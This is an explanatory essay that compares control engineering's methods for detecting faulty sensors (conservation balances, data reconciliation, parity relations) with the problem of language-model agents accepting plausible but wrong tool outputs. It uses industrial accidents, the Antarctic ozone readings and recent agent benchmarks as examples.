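# Where the sensor-fault analogy breaks down for the tool outputs of language-model agents

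## A sensor in a control loop and a tool in an agent's loop

Control engineering is the practice of making machines and processes behave as intended by measuring and correcting them automatically. A thermostat does this for a room and an autopilot for an aircraft. These systems depend on sensors, which can fail, so engineers have spent decades on designs that keep working, or at least stop safely, when a reading is false. A language-model agent depends on its tools in a similar way. It is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, reading what they return and choosing the next step. A tool may be a program, a database, a search engine or another model. If a tool returns a plausible but wrong result, the agent is in roughly the same position as a thermostat with a faulty thermometer. This similarity is a reason to consider using the engineers' defences for agents, but whether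 they suit agents depends on how closely the two loops match.

### Two loops

A control loop repeats three steps: sense, compute and actuate. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary on the companion site of a feedback textbook, treats this cycle as the core idea of control. LTH's *Systems Engineering/Process Control L1*, a lecture from Lund University, names the parts. The process, or plant, is whatever needs controlling. A sensor measures it, a controller uses the measurement to compute an action, and an actuator, such as a valve or motor, carries out that action.

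The lecture's worked example is a tank with a level sensor and an adjustable inflow. Suppose the controller must fill such a tank to 80% of its height and hold the level there. While the sensor reads below 80%, the controller keeps the inlet valve open, and the level rises by one percentage point a minute. When the reading reaches 80%, the controller shuts the valve.

The controller could work without the sensor. Someone who knew the tank's dimensions and the flow rate could calculate how long to leave the valve open and set a timer. This is open-loop control, in the LTH lecture's terms. It performs well only with a very accurate model of the tank, and it can't correct for an unexpected leak. Feedback control often works with a crude model, but it depends on the sensor instead, because any measurement error goes straight back into the process.

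An agent makes much the same swap when it uses a tool to look up a shop's stock instead of guessing from what the language model remembers. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) gives the loop in a few lines of code. On each turn, a surrounding program called the harness gathers the context, which includes the instructions and earlier messages. The model reads the context and outputs a tool call. The harness runs the call and appends the result, and the next turn begins. The task ends when the model replies without a tool call.

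Suppose such an agent does the purchasing for a shop. For each product, it calls an inventory lookup, which returns the number of units on the shelf. If the number is under 20, it calls a second tool that places an order with the supplier. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) states that sensors and actuators correspond to the inputs and outputs of tool calls. The parts of the two examples correspond as follows.

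| Control loop | In the tank | Agent's loop | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | The tank and its water | Outside world | Shelves, customers, suppliers |
| Sensor | Level sensor, reading in % | Tool output | Count from the inventory lookup |
| Controller | Program that compares the reading with 80% | Language model | Model that compares the count with 20 |
| Actuator | Inlet valve | Tool call | Purchase order |

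Strictly, the tool corresponds to the sensor, and the tool output corresponds to the sensor's reading. The tool output is whatever text or structured data the called program returns to the agent. The distinction between tool and output matters when something breaks, because the agent sees only the output.

### The same fault in both

The International Federation of Automatic Control's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management* defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation of some property of a system from its acceptable condition, and an error as the deviation of a measured or computed value from the true one. If a float jams at 60% while the water stands at 85%, the jam is the fault and the 25-point difference is the error.

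In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues classify failures by whether a warning signal accompanies them and by whether the content or the timing of the information is wrong. A tank's level sensor that sends an error code has failed with a signal. One that keeps sending 60% after the level has changed has an unsignalled content failure. Agent researchers call this kind of fault silent, meaning that a wrong reading or tool output arrives in the expected form with no error signal. For Avižienis and colleagues, however, a silent failure is one where nothing arrives at all.

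If the level sensor jams at 60% while the tank is filling, the controller compares 60 with 80 and leaves the valve open, which is the right decision for a tank at 60%. Twenty minutes later the water is at 80% and the valve should close, but the reading is still 60%. The valve stays open, and after another twenty minutes the tank overflows.

The purchasing agent can have a similar fault when its stock lookup reads from a cache, which stores earlier answers to reduce the load on the database. The cached count for one product is 47, but customers have since bought every unit. The lookup returns 47, a whole number in the usual field, and the agent compares it with 20 and orders nothing. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) lists a stale cache value among the ordinary troubles of deployed agents and describes it as "correctly typed and quietly wrong". As with the tank fault, a sensible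 rule runs on a false input, though here it causes too little action instead of too much.

Stuck gauges do happen. In the early hours of 11 December 2005, Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in England was filling with petrol when, at around 3 am, its level reading stopped changing. Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006) gives the pumping rate as 550 cubic metres an hour and the time by which the tank should have been full as 5.20 am. That makes nearly 1,300 cubic metres of fuel behind a motionless reading. Explosions and a fire followed. According to Competent Authority Strategic Management Group's *Buncefield*, the official account of the causes, the tank had two forms of level control: the gauge, which staff used to follow the filling, and an independent high-level switch that should have closed the operation down by itself. The switch was inoperable.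 (The controller in that loop was partly human, so a person at the screen is no guarantee either.)

### The case for the analogy

Both loops act on a world that they see only through reports. Decision theory has a standard formalism for this situation, the partially observable Markov decision process or POMDP, which *ProgAgent* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, credits to work by Åström in 1965. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the version from classical control as

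$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, w_t), \qquad o_t = g(s_t, v_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the true state of the world at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $o_t$ the observation, and $w_t$ and $v_t$ are random disturbances to the world and to the measurement. When the state is hidden, the controller never receives $s_t$. It picks its action from the history $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ by some rule, the policy. Zhu identifies the policy with the controller of classical control, and later in the same paper with one of the things a language model can learn from records of observations and actions. Control theorists have started to make the same move from their side: Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, treat physical states, memory and tool outputs as parts of one coupled dynamical system.

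*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines these symbols for tool use. The hidden state contains the user's intent, the actual implementation of every tool and the current health of every service, and the observations include tool outputs. It is useful to include the tool's health in the hidden state. If we do the same for the tank, its state becomes a pair, the level and the condition of the sensor. The pairs (60%, working) and (85%, stuck at 60%) then give the same observation, as do (47 units, fresh cache) and (0 units, stale cache). The policy depends only on the history, so it must treat two worlds with identical histories the same way, however good the controller or the model is. The fault can be detected only if something in the history differs.

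This does support the analogy. But the formalism is general enough to cover poker, and sharing it does not show that the same remedies work. That depends heavily on whether anyone knows $f$ and $g$, as the classical methods for estimating a hidden state assume in Zhu's account. An engineer can write $f$ for the tank in one line: the new level is the old level plus inflow minus outflow. The nearest equivalent for a shop's stock has to allow for theft, breakage and wrongly recorded deliveries.

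Results described in POMDP terms don't always concern silent faults either. Zhou and colleagues found that perturbing the observations reduced models' accuracy by less than 5%, but these perturbations were typos and paraphrases in the user's query and the tool descriptions. None of the benchmark's 22 perturbation types returns a well-formed wrong result, so the finding doesn't show how the purchasing agent would handle one.

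### *Tools Fail*, 2024

Sun, Min and colleagues gave an early statement of the silent-fault problem for language models in *Tools Fail* (2024). The paper is now dated, since the newest models in it are GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. Most recovery methods of the time assumed that a correct request gets a correct answer and that errors come with a message. Sun and colleagues argued that a tool's output is right only if the request, the context and the tool itself are all right, and that these go wrong in different ways. A malformed request usually triggers an error message, but a tool that makes a mistake usually doesn't, so they claimed that most tool failures are silent. They supported this with examples, such as a search engine with an incomplete database and an object detector that mistakes a tomato for an apple. They did not count failures in deployed systems, so "most" is a judgement.

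Their main experiment gave five models 300 arithmetic problems of the form 9 × (20 + 7), each with a calculator's result. In the broken-calculator condition, they changed a digit, inserted or removed digits, or flipped the sign, so a correct 25 might become 21, 205 or −25. GPT-3.5 solved 85.3% of the problems without a calculator, under its best prompt, 98.7% with a working one, and 22.7% with the broken one. GPT-4 dropped from 89.7% without a calculator to 76.0% with the broken one, and Gemini 1.5, the most robust of the five, dropped from 90.3% to 83.7%. The models tended to copy the wrong number and invent a justification for it.

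Warning the weaker models that the tool could be wrong helped them a lot. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81%. Detecting errors was easier than correcting them. When asked only to accept or reject the calculator's results, half of which were wrong, GPT-4 judged 92% correctly and GPT-3.5 79%, even without a warning. Models were more likely to reject a wrong result the more its digits differed from those of the right answer, while the numerical size of the error mattered much less.

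Calculator errors are relatively easy to check, though, because a model can do the sum itself and compare the results. Even so, the weaker models deferred to the tool. A model can't check a reported count of units on a shelf by doing arithmetic. In a second experiment, the wrong outputs were real mistakes by the object detector and action planner of a simulated household robot, and the models had a camera image to check them against. The best scores for the two models tested ranged from 60 to 69 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed faults and false alarms.

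Later agents still have this problem. Kraishan found that six newer models treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in 58.8%. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) saw this failure often enough to name it "silent ingestion".

### Where the mapping strains

In the tank, the controller opens the valve, and a separate level sensor shows whether water came in. A tool can both carry out an action and report its result. In *CoVe* (2026), another paper on training tool-using agents, a tool call may query the environment or modify it, and in either case the agent observes the result that the call returns. When the purchasing agent places an order, the supplier's system replies with a confirmation and an order number. That reply may be the only evidence that the order exists. If the supplier's software accepts the request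 and then loses it, the agent has a valid-looking confirmation but no goods are on the way. The tank equivalent would be a valve that reports its own position, on a tank with no level sensor. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that better reasoning does not determine whether an observation is faithful or an external side effect is correct, so a more capable model would not solve this problem.

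The agent also chooses what to measure. A level sensor measures the level of its tank whatever the controller does, but the inventory lookup returns the count for whichever product code the agent supplies, so a wrong code returns a correct count of the wrong item. Sun and colleagues classify this as an input error, and note that a well-formed request with mistaken content can produce a wrong output that passes unnoticed into later steps. The tool is working correctly in such a case, so a check on the tool alone would not find the error.

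A tank controller also takes repeated readings, so a stuck sensor leaves a long record. At Buncefield, the reading had been flat for more than two hours by the time the tank should have been full. The purchasing agent may look up the count once, decide, and finish, because a reply without a tool call ends the task. It would then have to notice anything odd about the 47 from that number alone.

### What the engineers' defences need

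Defences against a stuck level sensor depend on three conditions. The first is an invariant, a relation that correct data always satisfy. Inflow minus outflow must equal the change in the tank's contents, so if the inlet valve is open and nothing is flowing out, a constant level reading cannot be right. The size of the mismatch, which engineers call the residual, is a sign of the fault. The second condition is another source that fails independently of the sensor, such as a high-level switch with its own float and wiring. The third is that the estimator, which turns readings into a best estimate of the state of the world, is separate from the controller, so that the system judges whether to trust the level reading separately from deciding what to do with the valve.

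It is not obvious which relation the count of 47 should satisfy. The shop's website and the warehouse screen may both read from the same cache. A single model also reads the count, decides whether to rely on it and chooses whether to order, all in the same stretch of text.

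## How physical laws expose a faulty sensor

Engineers have four kinds of check for readings that break an invariant. The more complex checks catch faults that the simpler ones miss, but require the engineer to know more in advance.

### Four checks on a level reading

The simplest check is a range limit. A tank can't be less than 0% or more than 100% full, so a reading of 130% is false. To apply this check, the engineer needs to know only the limits of the tank and the sensor. However, a sensor stuck at 60% will always pass. The gauge at Buncefield had three alarms, for the "user", "high" and "high-high" levels. According to the Competent Authority Strategic Management Group, none could sound because the stuck reading stayed below all three levels.

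A rate limit compares successive readings. The tank in the earlier example fills by one percentage point a minute, so a jump from 60% to 75% in one minute must be an error. To set this limit, the engineer has to know the pump's maximum flow and the tank's size. The jammed sensor passes this check too, because its reading never changes. An alarm for unchanging readings would catch it, but the level in an idle tank doesn't change either, so the alarm has to account for whether water is flowing in.

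A conservation balance can expose a faulty level sensor by comparing the measured change in level with inflow minus outflow. If the inlet meter shows that ten minutes of filling should have raised the level from 60% to 70%, a sensor that still reads 60% leaves a residual of −10 points. This check requires the tank's capacity and a reading of every flow in or out. At Buncefield, pumping should have raised the contents of the 6-million-litre tank by about 9% of capacity in the first hour after the gauge stuck. *Buncefield report targets level gauging systems*, published by Process Engineering, records that the investigators later urged the industry to reconcile tank levels with pipeline flow measurements.

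The same balance was missing at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, when operators overfilled a distillation tower and the resulting explosion killed 15 people. Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* gives a feed rate of 20,000 barrels a day from 9.52 am, with no heavy product registering as leaving until 1 pm. At that rate, about 2,600 barrels entered in that time. *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), from CSB, the US chemical accident investigator, puts the liquid at 158 feet at 1.04 pm, when the control system showed 7.9 feet. A balance needs both flows, but the operator's screen showed only the product leaving the unit, not the liquid entering it.

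The most demanding check compares the reading with a dynamic model, an equation for how the process responds to commands over time. Chow (1980), in *Failure Detection System Design Methodology*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, gives one for a moving vehicle:

$$v(k+1) = \alpha\, v(k) + T\,u(k)$$

Here $v(k)$ is the speed at step $k$, $T$ is the time between steps, $u(k)$ is the commanded engine force divided by the vehicle's mass, and $\alpha$ is a constant between 0 and 1 that allows for friction and drag. If the measured speed departs from the prediction, either the speed sensor or the engine has a fault, so the model covers actuators as well as sensors. Unlike conservation of mass, the model needs a value for $\alpha$, and that value could be wrong.

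### Locating a bad flow meter

Suppose that a pipe carries 100 litres a minute according to meter A, and splits into two branches, which meters B and C read as 61 and 48. In steady flow, what goes in must come out, so the residual should be zero. Instead it is

$$r_1 = 100 - 61 - 48 = -9$$

Every meter has some random error, so a small residual is not evidence of a fault. If each meter's error has a standard deviation of 1 and the errors are independent, their variances add, and the residual has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. The observed −9 is more than five standard deviations from zero. If the errors are normally distributed, meters without faults would produce a residual that large about once in five million checks.

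So there is a fault, but the equation doesn't show where. A may read 9 too low, or B or C may read 9 too high. A leak can't explain the mismatch, because it would make the measured outflow smaller than the inflow, and here the outflow is larger. *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks* (Tamhane and Mah, 1985) shows that when the total balance is the only equation, the paper's test statistic has the same size for every meter, whatever the readings, so it can't identify the faulty one.

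Now suppose that C's branch splits again further on, and that meters D and E read 25 and 15. This gives a second balance:

$$r_2 = 48 - 25 - 15 = +8$$

Both residuals are large, and C is the only meter that appears in both. It enters the first with a minus sign and the second with a plus sign, so if C reads 8 or 9 too high, the first residual should be negative and the second positive by about the same amount, as they are here. Any explanation without C needs two faulty meters at once, such as B reading 9 too high and D reading 8 too low, which is possible but much less likely than a single fault in C.

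### Data reconciliation

A chemical plant may have far too many meters for anyone to do this by eye. Data reconciliation automates it by finding the flows that satisfy every balance while departing as little as possible from the readings. Tamhane and Mah give the usual least-squares form. If $y$ is the list of readings, $x$ the unknown true flows, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the meters' errors and $M$ the matrix of balance equations, the problem is

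$$\min_x\; (y-x)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (y-x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Mx = 0$$

and the solution is

$$\hat{x} = y - \Sigma M^\top (M \Sigma M^\top)^{-1} M y$$

The term $My$ is the list of residuals, here −9 and 8. Dividing by the variances assigns more of the correction to the less precise meters.

For the five meters in the example, the reconciled flows are 102.4, 58.6, 43.8, 26.9 and 16.9. These balance, apart from rounding, but they are bad estimates. The method assumes that every meter has only random error, so it spreads C's error over four meters that were working properly.

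An engineer should therefore test for a fault before using the reconciled values. The statistic is

$$\chi^2 = (My)^\top (M \Sigma M^\top)^{-1} (My)$$

If the meters are working properly and their errors are normally distributed, this statistic follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each independent balance. With two balances, it exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time, and here it is 36.4. To find the faulty meter, the engineer can leave out one meter at a time, treat its flow as unknown, and recalculate. Leaving out a meter uses up one of the two balances, so the 5% threshold falls to 3.84.

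| Meter left out | Balance that remains | Residual | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | C = D + E | +8 | 21.3 |
| C | A = B + D + E | −1 | 0.25 |
| D or E | A = B + C | −9 | 27.0 |

Only omitting C removes the discrepancy. Reconciling the other four readings then gives a flow of 39.5 in C's branch, so C reads about 8.5 too high. But the ties in the table mean that if D had been the faulty meter, these equations could not have distinguished it from E.

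Tamhane and Mah work through an example from an ammonia plant in which either of two hydrogen readings could be faulty, one on the feed and one on the unreacted gas. Leaving out either reading cuts the chi-square statistic from 15.8 to 0.29, so the balances alone can't show which is at fault. But leaving out the reading on the unreacted gas makes the reconciled hydrogen flows in five streams negative, which is impossible, so the feed reading is more likely to be the faulty one.

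### Parity relations

*Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems* (Chow and Willsky, 1984) puts checks like these into a common framework that divides fault detection into two stages. The first generates residuals from parity relations, and the second decides whether the residuals indicate a fault. *Optimally Robust Redundancy Relations for Failure Detection in Uncertain Systems* (Lou, Willsky and Verghese, 1985) defines parity checks as functions of the measurements' history that stay small, ideally zero, while the system operates normally.

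The construction relies on a trick that removes the unknown state of the world. Suppose that the state $x$ evolves as $x(k+1) = Fx(k)$ and the sensors read $y(k) = Hx(k)$, after subtracting the known effect of any commands. Stack up the readings from step $k-s$ to step $k$:

$$\begin{bmatrix} y(k-s) \\ y(k-s+1) \\ \vdots \\ y(k) \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} H \\ HF \\ \vdots \\ HF^s \end{bmatrix} x(k-s)$$

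The engineer then looks for a row of weights $w^\top$ that gives zero when multiplied by the matrix on the right. The same weights applied to the readings must also give zero for every $x$, so the engineer can run the check without knowing the true state. In the pipe example, three flows determine all five, so five readings leave two independent parity relations, and the calculation above used both.

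Rearranging a parity relation gives a substitute for one of the readings. Chow, Lou and colleagues (1984), in *Redundancy Relations and Robust Failure Detection*, call this a synthetic measurement. For instance, A minus B gives 39 for the flow through C. Getting this value without a duplicate of meter C is called analytical redundancy.

The pipe relations compare readings taken at the same moment, which Chow calls direct redundancy. Duplicate sensors that vote are the simplest case. Temporal redundancy compares readings taken at different times, and Chow's example uses a speed sensor and an accelerometer:

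$$r(k) = v(k) - v(k-1) - T\,a(k-1)$$

where $a$ is the measured acceleration. Take an aircraft flying at a steady 100 metres a second, with one reading per second, whose speed sensor suddenly starts to read 5 too high. The residual jumps to 5. One second later it is back to zero, because both of the speeds in the subtraction are now 5 too high. The fault is still there, but if the decision stage missed that single value, this residual gives no further clue.

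Chow's remedy is to predict the speed from its starting value and the accelerometer alone. The wrong speed readings never enter the prediction, so the residual stays at 5 for as long as the fault lasts. But the accelerometer's noise accumulates in the prediction, so the engineer has to restart the prediction periodically or correct it slightly at each step.

In the decision stage, faster detection usually means more false alarms. An alarm set at three standard deviations and checked once a minute would go off about four times a day on a healthy pipe. An alarm set at five would almost never go off on a healthy pipe, but it would usually miss errors smaller than about 8.7 litres a minute. Averaging several residuals first reduces the noise but delays the decision.

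The choice of relations matters at least as much. In an aircraft, acceleration is by definition the rate of change of speed, but it also depends on speed through aerodynamic forces, which engineers know only from experiments and can get quite wrong. Chow recommends building the residual on the definition. Lou and colleagues turned this advice into a general method that ranks possible parity relations by how close to zero their residuals stay across all of a set of plausible models of the system.

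### Where the checks fail

A slow drift can stay below the threshold for a long time. If meter C gained 0.05 litres a minute each day, its error would take over three months to reach three standard deviations of the first residual. Averaging a hundred residuals would cut this to about ten days, if the random errors are independent. Detecting the drift still requires something accurate to compare with. *Long-term changes in the total ozone mapping spectrometer* describes how the ozone readings of NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite drifted relative to a very stable instrument on the ground. Measurements from eight summers showed that the satellite's readings had fallen by 3% by 1986 and later by almost 7%.

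A leak can look like a faulty meter, because the equation assumes that the pipe doesn't leak. If the first balance had been fine and the second still +8, D or E might have been reading low, or 8 litres a minute might have been leaking into the ground. One procedure that Tamhane and Mah describe attributes the imbalance to a leak, a deposit or a badly specified equation only when no meter fits the evidence. The procedure also assumes that errors don't cancel, but they can. If B reads 5 too high and C reads 5 too low, the first residual doesn't change.

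Errors in a model cause false alarms. If the vehicle's true $\alpha$ is 0.97 and the engineer has used 0.98, then at 50 metres a second the residual is −0.5 at every step, even though every part is working. Raising the threshold stops the alarms but also hides real faults of that size. Removing the doubtful equation can leave some readings untested. When Tamhane and Mah removed the ammonia plant's equations for how it divides its recycled gas, the chi-square statistic fell to 0.08, but no remaining equation could test the hydrogen readings.

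The most common limit is probably a shortage of measurements. Plants leave many flows unmeasured because meters cost money or won't fit, and each unknown flow uses up an equation that could have checked something else. Extra equations can help even without extra meters. In another of Tamhane and Mah's examples, with four flows, the total balance is off by only 0.6 standard deviations, because one noisy meter contributes over 90% of the variance. Applying balances for the three chemical components to the same four readings gives a chi-square of 8.5, which exceeds the threshold of 7.8.

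### The Antarctic ozone readings

A limit based on past experience can also reject a correct reading. The famous case is the ozone hole, where NASA's software flagged very low satellite readings. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018), a first-hand account from NASA, confirms the flag. It contradicts the popular story that the software threw the readings away as errors and that nobody at NASA noticed the ozone loss until British scientists reported it from ground measurements in May 1985.

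The software estimated ozone by comparing the satellite's measurements with 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, with total ozone from 200 to 650 Dobson units. (One unit is a layer of pure ozone a hundredth of a millimetre thick.) It flagged values far outside that range as unreliable. Gavin (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, puts the cut-off at 180 units and says nobody had observed a value below 200 before 1983. When NASA processed the October 1983 data in mid-1984, the software rejected a large share of the Antarctic readings. According to Bhartia and McPeters, the team found the problem within hours and soon ruled out a broken instrument.

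They then compared the data with figures from the South Pole ground station, which had reported about 300 units, a normal value and roughly twice the satellite's. The station's figures were wrong because its operators had read the wrong channels on their instrument, according to Gavin, and the operators later withdrew them. This false but plausible reading delayed confirmation of the satellite's correct reading, which had looked implausible. New data from the station confirmed the satellite's reading in October 1984, and the team submitted a conference abstract that December, five months before the British paper appeared.

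Bhartia and McPeters have a stake in this version, and Joe Farman, who led the British work, gave a less favorable account. In an interview quoted in a reader comment under Gavin's article, he says that the software was flagging about 70% of the October data and nobody was looking. But the abstract is hard to reconcile with the popular story, and *Seven years of total ozone from the TOMS instrument* (1986) had already recorded the conflict between the satellite and the South Pole station. The popular story is still right that a plausibility limit flagged a real and important change as suspect. The damage was modest because the software kept the readings and people investigated them.

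The ozone limit was based on atmospheres that scientists had already seen, so a real value could fall outside it. A value of 150 Dobson units was unprecedented but possible. Conservation of mass doesn't depend on past readings, and it rules out a junction that steadily takes in 100 litres a minute and puts out 109. The engineer knew this before installing the meters, and it remains true when one of them fails, even if the meter sends no error code.

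## Which rules a tool output can be checked against

No law of nature requires a stock lookup to return 0 instead of 47, but some tool outputs can still be checked against rules that people designed. The rows of an invoice must add up to its total, and a program can calculate any difference as a residual, as mechanically as it tests a flow balance. The flow balance relies on conservation of mass, which water obeys whether or not anyone is measuring it. An invoice adds up because somebody designed invoices that way, and nobody has designed a similar rule for a paragraph of text.

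### From ledgers to prose

Tool outputs run from tightly constrained to almost unconstrained, roughly in this order:

| Output | What should hold | Error that breaks the rule | Error that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledgers and totals | Debits equal credits; rows add up to the total | Half of a payment is missing | The whole payment is missing |
| Typed records | Each field has the right type and a permitted value | A price of −5 | A price of 19 instead of 91 |
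| Database keys | Every identifier is unique and refers to a real record | An order from a customer who doesn't exist | An order under the wrong customer |
| Search results | Every result matches the query and none repeats | A 2019 paper in a search for 2024 | A matching paper is missing |
| Free prose | Nothing that a simple program can test | | A fluent summary of the wrong document |

The rules of ledgers come closest to those of physics. Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction as equal debits and credits, so the two totals must agree. *On Double-Entry Bookkeeping* (2014) sets out the mathematics of this system and notes that the accounts can hold quantities of different goods with no common unit, instead of money.

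An agent could check a shop's stock count against the shop's opening stock, deliveries and sales. If the shop started the week with 60 units of a product, received 40 and sold 100, it should have 0 left according to its books, so a cached count of 47 leaves a residual of +47. The agent would need to get the other three figures from a source other than that cache.

This balance applies only to the records, though. If someone steals five units from the shelf, the books still balance, and only a physical count will show the loss. The books also balance if a clerk forgets to enter a sale, since both halves of the entry are missing. A leak in a pipe, by contrast, does upset the flow balance, because conservation of mass applies to the water itself.

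A rule about types or permitted values works like a range limit on a tank, in that a wrong value can still pass. For example, an incorrect 47 passes a rule that requires a whole number. Rules about keys are a little different because they compare one record with another. They can show that customer 1041 exists, but not that this customer placed the order.

The ranking isn't strict. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) went through the documentation of 13 public APIs, the interfaces through which programs call online services. They found that 61 of the 84 operations allow an exact check, meaning one that any correctly working service must pass. These include all 43 searches and lists but only 5 of the 16 lookups of a single record by its identifier. A program can test each search result against the search condition,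 but it has little to compare a single record with. The purchasing agent's stock count is a lookup of this kind. Dip and colleagues expect a lower share of exact checks for undocumented or free-text tools, since the services they studied were well documented.

### An order list with its end missing

Suppose the purchasing agent asks a tool for the week's customer orders so it knows how much to buy from the supplier. The full list has five rows, for 120, 80, 200, 150 and 50 units, or 600 in total. The tool has a size limit and returns only the first three rows.

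Every row is valid. The quantities are positive whole numbers and the customers exist. The quantities add up to 400, and the stated total is also 400 if the tool calculates it from the rows it returns. None of the checks in the table finds an error, so the agent buys 400 units to fill orders for 600.

Suppose the database adds up the full list before the tool shortens it, and sends the total, 600, along with the rows. Accountants and programmers call this a control total. The residual is 400 − 600 = −200, so something is missing. A count of the rows would work too, with a residual of −2. A dictionary entry on *batch control* gives another method, numbering the records consecutively. That would reveal a gap in the middle of the list, but it wouldn't help here, because rows 1, 2 and 3 look like a complete list unless the agent knows there should be a row 5.

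A control total can miss errors that cancel. If the 120 becomes 130 and the 80 becomes 70, the sum is still 600. It also can't detect a correct quantity entered under the wrong customer. To catch that error, programmers add up a field whose sum has no meaning, such as the customer numbers, and call the result a hash total. If customer number 1041 becomes 1014, the hash total falls by 27 while the quantities still add up to 600.

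An IBM manual from the punched-card era describes both kinds of total, and US banks still use them. According to Nacha's *ACH File Overview*, every batch in the format for American interbank payments ends with a record of the number of entries, their total value and a hash total, and the file ends with another such record. The Missouri Office of Administration requires similar checks in the state's computer systems because someone reading the data may have no way of knowing what it should be, and the same reason applies to agents.

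England had a case much like the order list in 2020. UKAuthority's *PHE confirms file size issue caused Covid-19 undercounting* reports that Public Health England left 15,841 positive Covid-19 tests out of its daily figures between 25 September and 2 October because some files exceeded a maximum size. FlowingData's *Excel spreadsheet limit leads to 16000 Covid-19 cases left off daily count* (2020) quotes the Guardian's explanation that a lab sent its results as a plain list of values, which can be any length, and staff loaded the list into Excel. Excel cuts off everything beyond row 1,048,576, or row 65,536 in older versions.

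England was reporting around 8,200 cases a day, so about two days' worth of cases went missing over eight days. The patients still got their results, but *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, a study of the consequences, records that contact tracers received the cases late. If the lab had sent a row count and someone had compared it with the number of rows loaded, the mismatch would have revealed the problem at the first oversized file.

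### Who has to write the rule

The agent can't calculate the control total for the order list, because the total depends on rows it never received. Whoever holds the full list must calculate it before anything can shorten the list. The data supplier also has to keep the total correct as the system changes. If the shop starts recording returns as negative rows and nobody updates the program that calculates the total, complete lists will start failing the check.

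Even in banking, many files of euro payments lack the required transaction count and control sum, or contain wrong ones, according to ABN AMRO's notice to customers, *Avoid rejection of your SEPA batches*. Online services often don't supply a count or control sum at all. When Dip and colleagues asked for more records per page than a service allows, 6 of the 14 services they could test returned a shorter page with no error.

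*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often public API descriptions include rules that a program can enforce. Of the 721,320 parameters (the fields a caller fills in) in 2,501 descriptions, only 15.2% had such a rule, for example a list of permitted values or a numerical limit. These rules apply to requests, not outputs, but a service that misreads a request can return a well-formed answer to a different question.

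Li and colleagues then sent malformed requests to services from 27 vendors. Leaving aside requests that the service interpreted correctly anyway, all 111 that broke a machine-checkable rule produced an error. Of the 61 that broke a rule stated only in the documentation's prose, 44 failed silently. The requests went through Monid, a company that resells access to many services, and Monid's software raised 110 of the 111 errors. The researchers are affiliated with Monid, so they have an interest in the result. But the mechanism is hard to dispute, because software can't enforce a rule that nobody has written in a form it can read.

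Writing a rule can take very little work. One service accepted at least 18 terms for a person's department, but its documentation gave only one as an example. Twelve language models filled in this field a total of 88 times and never chose an accepted term, so the service returned no results and no error. With the list of terms in the machine-readable description, the failures fell to 0 out of 89.

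But suppliers must also maintain their lists of accepted values. A car-listing service gave the options for a vehicle's condition as "used or new", although it also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When the task was to find those cars, the models chose "used" all 23 times and got plausible listings of the wrong cars.

### Checking an answer with more queries

Sometimes the user of a tool can create an invariant without the supplier's help. Dip and colleagues do this for searches that return a count. If $N$ is the number of records that match a condition, then

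$$N(A \text{ and } B) + N(A \text{ and not } B) = N(A)$$

Suppose a catalogue contains 150 tumour samples, of which 110 passed quality control and 40 did not. The agent asks how many tumour samples passed. The harness then automatically sends two more queries, one for tumour samples that didn't pass and one for all tumour samples. As with the flows at the pipe junction, it checks that the parts add up to the total, here 110 + 40 = 150.

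Now suppose the agent uses the wrong name for the quality filter and the service ignores it. All three queries return 150, and the residual is 150 + 150 − 150 = 150. None of the three answers looks wrong by itself. In practice, 10 of 15 public services ignored at least one plausible but wrong filter name. The worst returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225.

The identity can also hold despite a fault. If a search for batch_1 also matches batch_10, a search for everything except batch_1 leaves out both, and the two counts still add up to the total. Dip and colleagues wrote six new kinds of fault after finalizing their method. The identity failed, as it should, in 122 of 216 tests, but never for two of the six kinds.

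The identity can also fail when nothing is wrong. If five of the tumour samples have no quality result on record, a database may leave them out of both the passed and the not-passed counts, and the sum comes out five short. The identity held on all 25 queries to live services, which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

The method can't correct a badly chosen query either. Dip and colleagues worked out that the identity would have caught 8 of 60 wrong answers that agents had given when using real services. In 38 of the 60 cases, the identity held because the agent had written a different query from the one it needed and the service had answered that query consistently.

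### Rules learned from clean runs

If the supplier offers no rule and extra queries can't create one, a program can look for regularities in past outputs. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, tried this on ToolMaze, a benchmark of multi-step tasks in which the researchers decide which tools go wrong. They took records of 400 tasks without faults and ran a short program to find rules for each tool. It looked for patterns such as these:

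- a field is always present and always has the same type
- a field repeats a value from the request, such as a flight number, in at least two calls
- a number is positive in at least three outputs
- a category, such as a currency, takes no more than eight values over at least four outputs
- one date never comes after another
- two numbers fit a straight line, $y = \alpha x + \beta$, in at least four outputs.

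The program kept a rule only if every output obeyed it. Panthi and Abdelfattah divided the tasks into five groups and tested each group with rules from the other four, so that no task was tested against rules it had supplied. This produced 15,041 rules across the five sets in seconds, without calling a language model.

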